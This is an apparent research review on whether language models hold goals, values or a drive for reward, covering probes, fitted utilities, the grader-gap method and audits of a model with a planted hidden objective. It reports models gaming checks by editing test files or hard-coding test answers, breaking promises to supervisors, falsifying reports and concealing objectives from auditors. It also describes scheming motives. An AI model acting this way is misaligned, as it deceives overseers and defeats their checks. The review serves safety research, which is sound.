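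Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Another grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up this key 67.3 percent of the time. It reached the goal 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent in the same grid without a key.

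An observer who fitted a reward function to these runs would probably give the key a positive weight. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explains how keys open doors and stresses getting the key first. Picking up the key could therefore reflect a false belief about how to reach the goal, if the model misapplied this advice, or an extra goal of collecting keys.

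The 75 percent figure should also be read with caution, because only about 3 percent of the model's moves in that grid were non-optimal, and Arghal and colleagues don't report how many such moves would head for the key by chance. On an open grid, about half of all possible moves bring the agent closer to any given square.

### Comparing the moves with the model's own map

Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before it began to reason, to see whether its mistakes came from a wrong picture of the grid. They trained probes to predict what a square held from these activations and the square's coordinates. A small nonlinear probe was right for about 70 percent of squares. On 11-by-11 grids it reached 75.7 percent, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The decoded maps usually marked the real goal square as a goal, but they also marked its neighbours and often missed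 walls. The probe's best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average.

The researchers then worked out which moves would be optimal if the decoded map were correct. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on that map, as were 57.9 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures may come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

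However, the moves fit the real grid slightly better than they fit the decoded map. On average across the grid sizes, 86.9 percent of moves were optimal on the real grid. We would expect the opposite if the model acted on the decoded map, so the map is probably a rough copy of whatever guides the moves. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by considering several likely positions for the agent and the goal, but this looser standard would accept more moves regardless of what guided them.

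After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the map decoded by the probes fell from 75 to 60 percent, but the model's next move became easier to predict. A decoder that predicted up to ten moves at once got the first one right 41.5 percent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 percent after. For the first five moves together, the activations from before reasoning gave more accurate predictions, at 7.3 percent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the layout to choosing its next step.

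Random guessing would get the first move right 25 percent of the time and all of the first five 0.1 percent of the time, so the activations contain some information about later moves. But comparing the results with those of probes that see only the grid, as was done in Craftax, would show how much of the plan can be predicted without the activations.

The quantity closest to a value function in this study was the distance to the goal, which probes could estimate with an average error of about three steps. Positions with fewer steps remaining are better in this task, so a network that tracked the distance would have most of the information it needed to compare positions.

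Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by patching in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different position. Patching one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 runs. Patching every layer at once always did, but replacing everything the model has computed from the text of the grid is almost the same as showing it another grid. As with some of the Sokoban probes, the researchers could decode a state from the model without being able to steer the model with it. The study is therefore some evidence that the model represents where its goal is, but little evidence that the decoded representation guides its choices. The researchers also found nothing that corresponds to how much reaching the goal matters.

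### Units that predict a correct answer

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a value function more directly. They define the value of a partly written solution as the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from there. Their main models had already been trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

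A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each token, every layer passes on a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Xu and colleagues call each number in this list a neuron. Their method has four steps:

1. They record the hidden states at one layer while the model solves many problems.
2. They train a probe, a small two-layer network, to turn each hidden state into an estimate V of the chance of success.
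3. They rank the units by the size of the probe's weights on them and remove the lowest-ranked ones.
4. They test whether the remaining units can predict, before the model has written anything, whether its answer will be correct.

Training in the second step makes the following errors as small as possible:

γ · V(next state) − V(current state), at every step before the end

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − V(last state), at the end

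Each estimate has to agree with the next, and the last has to agree with the result. The discount factor γ is almost exactly 1.

The probe predicted about as well with 1 percent of the units as with all of them, but its accuracy was modest. Xu and colleagues measure accuracy by the chance that the probe scores a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong, where 0.5 is guessing. Before the model started writing, the average over four models and two sets of questions was 0.67. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted better than the probe on both sets, so some of the signal at that stage may only reflect how hard the question looks. At the end of a written solution, the probe's score was mostly above 0.8.

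To find out whether the model needs these units, Xu and colleagues set 1 percent of the units in a single layer to zero and tested the model on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. They did this separately for four layers:

| Units set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Top-ranked units from the value probe | 20.3% |
| Random units | 74.6% |
| Top-ranked units from a probe trained to predict the next token | 76.4% |
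| Units with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Units chosen by Wanda, a method for pruning networks | 65.8% |

In the worst case, accuracy fell to 1.2 percent. Removing the value units from one layer also cut accuracy on GSM8K, another set of mathematics problems, from 93.0 to 52.8 percent. Accuracy rose from 42.6 to 46.2 percent on one test of factual recall and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 percent on another.

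Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on different solutions might pick out different units. The value units might also overlap with those that have unusually large activations, so zeroing them could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to value. In one layer, they zeroed several kinds of units and weights that other researchers had linked to extreme activations or other large effects. This lowered MATH500 accuracy by at most 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for the value units. The difference makes the second confound less likely but does not rule it out. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication that improved their understanding of the results.

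Answer length might also explain the contrast with factual recall, since solving a mathematics problem takes many more tokens than naming a fact. Suppose the damage ruins one token in 500, and a single ruined token spoils the answer. A ten-token answer would then be intact 98 percent of the time, but a 400-token solution only 45 percent. A fair comparison would need a task that requires long answers but no reasoning, such as copying out a passage.

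### Expected success is not a goal

Even without these problems, if the units did encode the chance of success, it would not follow that success is the model's goal. A student who secretly wants to fail an exam can estimate the chance of passing as accurately as one who wants to pass, because the estimate is a belief that either student could use.

The collapse in accuracy shows that the model needs the units to solve problems, but not that it uses them as values, since it may just have lost the ability to work competently. A better test would lower the estimate while the model tries one approach to a problem. If the model uses the estimate as a value, it should switch to another approach and pursue it competently. Xu and colleagues name such targeted steering as a next step. They also suggest that the units could help researchers study reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes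 its grader rewards, but they have not tested this.

They did build a system that chooses by such estimates. They trained a second probe to estimate how much each paragraph of a solution raises or lowers the chance of success, and called the units it relies on "dopamine neurons". A search program then had the model write four versions of the next paragraph and kept the one with the highest score. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3 percent with this method, compared with 66.1 percent when the program picked a version at random. The estimate causes the choice of paragraph here because the search program compares the scores, but the experiments do not show that the model compares them on its own.

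The training reward may not have created the value units. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1 percent of units before and after reinforcement learning. Of all the units in either group, about 28 percent were in both, compared with 0.5 percent for groups chosen at random. Much of the signal therefore seems to predate the reward that someone might use to explain it.

The names of these units come from neuroscience, where the role of similar cells is disputed. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, a study of two macaques, found neurons in two brain areas that encoded estimates of how good each option was. In one of these areas, the estimates flipped when the animal's choice had an unlikely result. But in 2021 Hayden and Niv questioned whether brains choose by computing and comparing values at all. Recordings alone cannot settle this,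 for the same reason that probes alone cannot. Xu and colleagues say they intend the names only as an analogy between what the units compute and what the cells compute.

### Utilities fitted to stated choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, began with the stated preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They then prompted each model to choose which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They presented each pair in both orders, usually several times.

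They then fitted a utility to every outcome, in much the same way as the building manager fitted a collision weight to the robot's logs. Each utility varies randomly around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ, and

P(model chooses x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and the variances σ² add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome 84 percent of the time.

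The larger the model, the better these utilities predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fit. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

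These results support the predictive claim. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the activations produced by its description alone. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the directly fitted utilities. They conclude that the models represent utility internally. The activations do seem to contain information about what the model will choose, but the probe may be detecting something else, such as how welcome most people would find the outcome. A model can learn that from text without basing its own choices on it. Editing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether choices change accordingly would help distinguish these possibilities, but the study edited the model through further training instead.

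That edit, which Mazeika and colleagues call utility control, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer as a simulated assembly of citizens would. The model's agreement with the assembly on questions held back from training rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. Its rate of naming the highest-utility option in open questions fell only from 36.6 to 30.0 percent, which suggests that the change reached beyond A-or-B answers. The training adjusted the model's answers directly, without locating and rewriting a stored utility. The held-back questions used the same 373 outcomes as the training questions, so they mostly tested new pairings. The result shows that training can change the preferences a model expresses, which is a form of the training claim.

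### Does one set of utilities fit?

One objection is that the order of the options affects the answers. When a model has no clear preference, it often gives the same letter whichever outcome that letter stands for. GPT-4o tended to answer A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues argue in an appendix that a fixed letter is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the utilities then predict held-out choices much better. This is a reasonable defence of the averaging, but it doesn't establish indifference, because a model that always answered A regardless of the outcomes would give the same split.

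*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) later disputed the assumption that inconsistent answers are random noise around one ranking. It argues that the inconsistencies have a structure and that several rankings predict choices better than one. It tests a rule that holds if every outcome's utility has the same kind of noise. Under this rule, a model that chooses a parrot over a horse 60 percent of the time and a horse over a kayak 80 percent of the time should choose the parrot over the kayak at least 80 percent of the time.

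Breaking this rule does not by itself refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their formula allows some utilities to vary more than others. Suppose the parrot has a mean utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while the horse and the kayak have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. The formula then gives a 63 percent chance of choosing the parrot over the horse and a nearly 100 percent chance of choosing the horse over the kayak, but only a 75 percent chance of choosing the parrot over the kayak. The finding that several rankings predict better than one is a more serious problem. If it holds up, anyone who explains a model's behaviour by citing its utilities also has to identify which ranking applied, and why.

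Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied six models' numerical judgements, such as how much a person would pay for a particular flight or hotel. They found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so these results are only indirect evidence about the models' own.

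### Working for a preferred outcome

The most direct challenge is an experiment by Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They accepted that the utilities predict choices and asked whether a model does better work to bring about an outcome it ranks highly. They repeated the fitting procedure with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted held-back choices with 94.4 percent accuracy on average. They then gave each model four kinds of writing task, including essays and translations, framed as competitions in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of other language models compared a piece written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without knowing which was which.

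| Comparison | How often the panel preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, against low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make an effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer in the prompt, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance and was not significant for any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling the models to make an effort produced a significant improvement in 25 of the 28, so the models could do better and the panel could detect the difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence that the outcomes it prefers motivate it in other settings.

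The harmful outcomes lowered the quality of the work, so the models responded to at least some descriptions of what winning would lead to. This weakens the objection that the models did not believe in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and the worse writing may be a milder form of refusal.

Another reply is that preferences could guide which option a model selects without affecting how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues that is consistent with this: models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The fitted utilities may therefore help to forecast which charity a model will recommend, but they give no reason to expect a model to write a better essay when it likes the prize.

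## Testing whether a model pursues reward itself

A model that doesn't write a better essay for a cause it ranks highly might still write a better one for a higher score. When people say that a trained model did something "for the reward", they may literally mean that the model pursues reward and produces working code or an honest report only as a way to get it. This is the version of the operative claim in which the objective is reward itself.

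### Why reward need not become the aim

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning gives little reason to expect a trained agent to pursue reward itself. The essay calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as those that recognize trash and move the gripper towards it. The robot wasn't considering the button when it picked up the trash, so the presses didn't strengthen any tendency to seek button presses. If it later works out what the button does, it will have a reason not to press it, because doing so would gradually train it to press the button and ignore trash.

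Turner argues that training favours everything that goes along with reward as strongly as it favours getting reward. This is a reply to the objection that training keeps whatever earns the most reward, and so must favour agents that want reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward. The CoinRun agent that ran past moved coins had learned to pursue something that went along with reward in training. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people mostly pursue other things.

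Turner accepts that reward can become an aim. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be strengthens that thought, and some people do come to care about reward in this way. The essay is about policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, and Turner notes that language models, which learn from text before reinforcement learning begins, might be different.

### How training could produce a reward-seeker

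Critics of the essay reply that a policy-gradient method can produce a network that pursues reward. In a task with two levers, where the left one gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives nothing, a network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If engineers then freeze its weights and swap the rewards, it keeps pulling the left lever. But suppose they train a network that has a memory and receives each reward as an input, and they swap the rewards from time to time during training. With its weights frozen, this network will switch levers after a few unrewarded pulls, because it has learned to use reward as evidence about what to do next.

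The example shows that such training can produce pursuit of reward, which is consistent with Turner's claim that it need not. But the example can't show whether the network would choose reward over the task, because collecting payouts is the whole task in this game.

The case is stronger for language models, which are trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning starts. If a model reasons about its grader and scores well as a result, training can strengthen that reasoning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that working out what the grader rewards is a good strategy in many environments, so more training should make models more likely to learn it.

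Language models do cheat. For example, a model asked to write a program may instead hard-code the answers to the unit tests, which are small checks that the program works. People usually call this reward hacking, but *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that the term has two meanings. It can mean undesired behaviour that training reinforces because the reward function scores it highly, or cheating on a task described in the model's prompt. A model can do either without caring about reward.

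Turner made a related point in December 2025, replying to people who thought reward hacking had refuted the 2022 essay. He argued that hard-coding test answers is an unintended way to satisfy a flawed task and doesn't show that the model pursues reward for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment that nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, copying text about AI from its training data, or pursuing reward as a means to something else. But Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

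### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, use a broader definition than Turner's. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, even if it doesn't tamper with anything. In one example, a user asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model answered 4. This looks like the choice in Turner's definition, reward over the task, but they picked the transcript by hand. Across their tests of this kind, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader 39 to 42 percent of the time, so the models didn't make that choice reliably.

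Such tests have a further weakness, which is that a capable model may realize that it is taking one. Højmark and colleagues show a model choosing the user's preference over the stated grader's because it thinks the real graders will reward that. They therefore changed what models believe by training them instead of telling them:

1. They chose a pair of harmless coding styles, such as building a list with a one-line "list comprehension" or with a longer loop.
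2. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions. It wrote as many again in which another authority prefers loops.
3. They trained one copy of the model under study on both sets of documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

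The other authority was either language model users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law. The documents describe each authority's preferences but never how an AI behaves, so the model has no example to imitate.

The result is the grader gap:

grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it and the other authority opposes it) − (rate when the grader opposes it and the other authority prefers it)

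Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 percent of its outputs and the second in 35 percent. The gap is 80 − 35 = 45 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that favoured the other authority by the same margin would score −45, and one that ignored both would score 0.

Højmark and colleagues also express the gap in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a model that already uses a style 95 percent of the time can increase its use by at most 5 percentage points. In the example, the log-odds gap is 1.39 − (−0.62), or about 2.0.

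Teaching a model only that the grader likes comprehensions, then checking whether it uses more of them, is not enough to show that it pursues reward. A model that wants to please its users could also use more comprehensions, if it infers that users must like what the grader likes. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in their early experiments. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that an EU regulation favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply and switched to comprehensions. The shift was about the same whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not tell from the test which one the model was trying to please.

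Giving two authorities opposite preferences removes this ambiguity for that pair. If the documents state that users want loops, a belief that users want comprehensions can't explain why a model writes them. Both copies also read plenty about both styles, so the gap can't come from mere exposure to a style. If the researchers had tested the grader only against OpenAI's leadership, a gap could still mean that the model was trying to serve users and treated the grader as the better guide to what they want. The researchers therefore needed to test the grader against each authority in turn.

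### A gap that grew during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (versions saved at different points) from a reinforcement-learning run of o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint required 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of three pairs of styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

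Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more obedient to any authority it had read about. But the growth was uneven, and in a test that combined coding with ethical dilemmas, the estimated probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 17 percent.

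They then used documents about honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model needed a tool to finish its task but could get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
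|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any of the documents. Documents saying that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, while documents saying that it rewards honesty almost eliminated the broken promises. Someone who saw only the copy given the honesty documents might have concluded that it valued keeping its word. In a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, the gap between the two copies was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

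The method also picked out two open models that had learned to cheat in training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood had rewarded the models for code that passed unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. After this training, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something more general than that trick. The difference between the models is also consistent with Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b became more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi.

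### Checking the method on models with a known aim

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the method identifies the right authority by building three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. For each organism, they told the original model which authority to please in situations where the three disagreed, and kept the runs in which it complied. They then rewrote the reasoning in those runs to present pleasing that authority as the model's own goal, and trained the organism on the results.

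On short Python tasks, every organism's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing organism, for example, had a gap of 81 points against users. But on the other three tests, the user-pleasing organism leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the organism, not the method. The original model already favoured the grader, and the user-pleasing organism had learned its aim least well. It named users as its priority in answer to 82 percent of direct questions, while the others named theirs in answer to 94 and 99 percent. This explanation is plausible, and training did move the gap towards users. But the result means the method can detect a change in a model's priorities without correctly identifying which authority the model puts first.

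Training on the documents changes a belief, as intended, but another check showed that it also weakens the disposition the researchers are trying to measure. Before reading the documents, the organisms sided with their own authority in 67 to 72 percent of new conflicts. Afterwards they did so in 37 to 46 percent, still about three times the rate for either rival.

Better recall might also explain why the gap grew during o3's training, since the late checkpoint mentioned what it had learned from the documents more often in its written reasoning. When Højmark and colleagues counted only responses whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still grew. But this check is weak, because on ten of the 14 tests it left at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's responses. The finding also comes from a single training run.

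### A cause without a location

The grader gap is good evidence for the predictive claim on tasks like those tested, because a late o3 checkpoint's beliefs about its grader predicted its coding style and whether it kept a promise. The comparisons before and after training also support the claim that reinforcement learning with these rewards made the model more sensitive to its grader.

The evidence for the operative claim is causal but incomplete. In the barber example, we could test whether Larry is going for a haircut by convincing him that Gus has stopped cutting hair and seeing whether he stays at home. Højmark and colleagues similarly changed a belief of the model's, and its choices changed in a way that would make sense if it wished to please the grader. Davidson would count this as evidence that the wish helps cause the behaviour. But they changed the belief by retraining the whole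 model and did not look for the wish inside it, so the representation claim remains untested.

The system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 provides some evidence from the model's internals. Passages quoted by a commenter under the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describe directions in the model's activations that correspond to awareness of a grader. When Anthropic steered the activations away from these directions, Claude did less of three things that graders seemed to encourage, and its reward fell. Most of the changes were superficial changes in style and presentation. Anthropic thinks this awareness is usually a passive belief that somebody will grade the work. Steering against it may therefore have been closer to hiding the grader from the model than to weakening the model's pursuit of the grader's approval, much as subtracting the cheese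 vector mostly hid the cheese from the maze network.

The grader gap also can't show why a model wants to please its grader. One model might value approval for its own sake, while another might seek it to stop its developers from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers both, and the two would behave the same way while a grader is present.

### Other motives that fit

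Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives besides the desire for reward would look much the same in training. It calls a motive fit if it leads to behaviour that training preserves, so that the motive goes on influencing what the AI does once it is in use. A model might have any of these:

- It wants high reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. This is the classic reward-seeker.
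- It wants a high return for its current action, without regard to the other actions in the episode.
- It wants to be the model that its developers choose to deploy, even if that means giving up some reward.
- It has a long-term goal, and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Redwood Research calls this a schemer.
- It has no single aim of this kind, only a collection of drives and habits that together score well.

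The first two produce identical behaviour if reward comes only at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models, because every action in the episode then has the same return. Under any of the first four, a model would have reason to follow the grader's preferences whenever grading decides what happens next, so each could produce a large grader gap. Habits that make no reference to a grader should produce little or no gap, so the experiments count against such habits as a complete explanation of the late o3 checkpoint's behaviour.

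Redwood Research also describes a model that wants to help but believes that users want whatever gets rewarded. The grader gap should help rule out this motive, because such a model should write loops if it learns from the documents that users want them.

Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" to distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that wants to be deployed. Developers would truthfully offer the model full control of its weights and training process inside a sealed environment. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers to discard it afterwards, because it cares only about the current episode. A model that wants to be deployed should refuse, to avoid being discarded. A schemer should also refuse, so a refusal would not show that a model is safe.

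The test works only if the model believes the offer, and Redwood Research warns that training models on their answers could teach them to distrust such offers. The list of motives is also theoretical. It rests on arguments about which motives are simple and which would survive training, and Redwood Research expects real models to have mixtures of them.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

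Researchers can also plant an objective in a model and see whether an audit finds it. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), Marks and colleagues did this earlier that year, when they had four human teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited biases in reward models, the networks that stand in for human judgement in training, and concealed this. Sheshadri and colleagues made a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it publicly.

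They first trained the model on documents describing 52 supposed biases, for example that reward models like responses that recommend films or write numbers with needless decimal places. They then used DPO, preferring the response in each training pair that exploited more biases. They left five biases out of this stage, so the model had read about them but never been trained to exploit them. Finally, they trained the model not to reveal what it was doing.

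DPO also made the model exploit the five omitted biases more. This is what we would expect if the model does what it believes reward models like, and anyone who had adopted that explanation beforehand could have predicted it. A collection of separate habits would not explain the result, since training had never reinforced those behaviours. Training that only imitated high-scoring responses generalized less well to the omitted biases, so training on the documents is not enough to produce the effect.

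An auditor who didn't know about the objective would have had trouble finding it. Before the last stage of training, an automated interviewer could get the model to admit what it was doing. Afterwards, the model almost never confessed, even when the interviewer knew the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried two less direct approaches: having the model write the user's side of the conversation, and having it complete a sentence about why "the assistant" was behaving strangely. Marks and colleagues had obtained relevant information from 1.2 percent of samples with the first and 11.4 percent with the second, but both essentially failed in the replication.

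Sheshadri and colleagues learned more by looking inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on the original Llama model, and examined the 20 features that were most active just before the model answered. One was active when the model recommended a film, added a pointless decimal or exploited any of several other biases. It was also active on the training documents that described the biases. This is some evidence for the representation claim, because it links different behaviours to a common source.

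However, the same feature responds to chemistry and technology in the original model, so its meaning is unclear. Sheshadri and colleagues also knew what they were looking for, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. They did not report turning it down to see whether the model stopped exploiting biases, which is the experiment needed to show that the feature helps cause that behaviour.

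Audits of this kind assume that the model actually has the planted objective. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked this assumption for 13 models from AuditBench, a collection of models with documented hidden traits.

To pass, a model had to show its trait in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Seven of the 13 passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the method may have failed, or the model may have had little of the trait to find.

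## Testing whether a model's account of its weights shares a cause with its choices

The model with the planted objective almost never revealed it, but its developers had trained it to keep the objective secret. We could ask a model without such training how much weight it gives each consideration, but it might name the right weights without drawing on whatever guides its choices. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for decades.

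### People explaining their own choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

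In another study, 152 students read an extract from a novel. Some read a version without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. Leaving out the passage did not detectably change the extract's emotional impact, yet 86 percent of the students who had read the passage thought it had increased the impact. Students who saw the passage only afterwards predicted almost exactly the effect that the others reported. This suggests that the readers explained their reactions as an outsider would, by judging what was likely to have moved them.

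Nisbett and Wilson admitted that the stockings' position may have been only one of several causes of people's choices, and that people may have denied its influence to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the study tests whether people know what caused their decision process, not whether they can observe that process. A shopper could correctly report comparing the pairs and liking the last one best without knowing that the order caused this preference. This is a fair defence of introspection, but the shopper's explanation is still inadequate if we want it to name the cause of the choice.

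Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26 percent counting those identified later. Their explanations of swapped photographs were as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations of real choices, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

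The main criticism is that people may notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version in which 41 participants chose between colour photographs, with eight swaps each. Participants reported 56 percent of the swaps at the time but could identify 84 percent after learning about the trick. Their pupils also widened, a usual sign of surprise, at swaps they hadn't reported. Nine of the ten participants who never mentioned a swap said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

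So people may be less blind to their choices than the original study suggested. But eight of those ten also said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. Whether or not they believed those reasons, they could give them for a choice they had never made, so the fluency of an explanation is weak evidence about its source.

Some recent evidence is more favourable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine attributes per option, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also fitted weights to the choices. On average, reported and fitted weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.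 Many participants had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

To test whether people had merely worked out their weights from their choices, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to guess the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the people who made the choices seem to have had information that the observers lacked. They may have got it by introspection, but the comparison doesn't show where it came from.

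### Choosing for Jason Bourne

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers with famous names, each of whom chooses between two options of a single kind. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. For each character, they drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. An option's score is the sum of its attributes, each rescaled to its range and multiplied by its weight. The character prefers the option with the higher score.

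The vacuum systems below come from one of the study's prompts. The weights and the ranges used to rescale the attributes are invented for illustration.

| Attribute | System A | System B | A minus B, as a share of the range | Bourne's weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power (air watts) | 597 | 926 | −0.47 | −40 | +18.8 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | +0.15 | 80 | +12.0 |
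| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | +0.40 | −90 | −36.0 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | +0.70 | 30 | +21.0 |
| Filtration (percent) | 97 | 95 | +0.20 | 50 | +10.0 |

The contributions add up to +25.8, so this Bourne prefers System A. He likes noise and dislikes suction power, which nobody would guess from general knowledge about vacuum cleaners.

The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
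2. They had the models make new choices for each character and used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted those choices. For GPT-4o, these fitted weights correlated with the characters' intended weights at 0.84.
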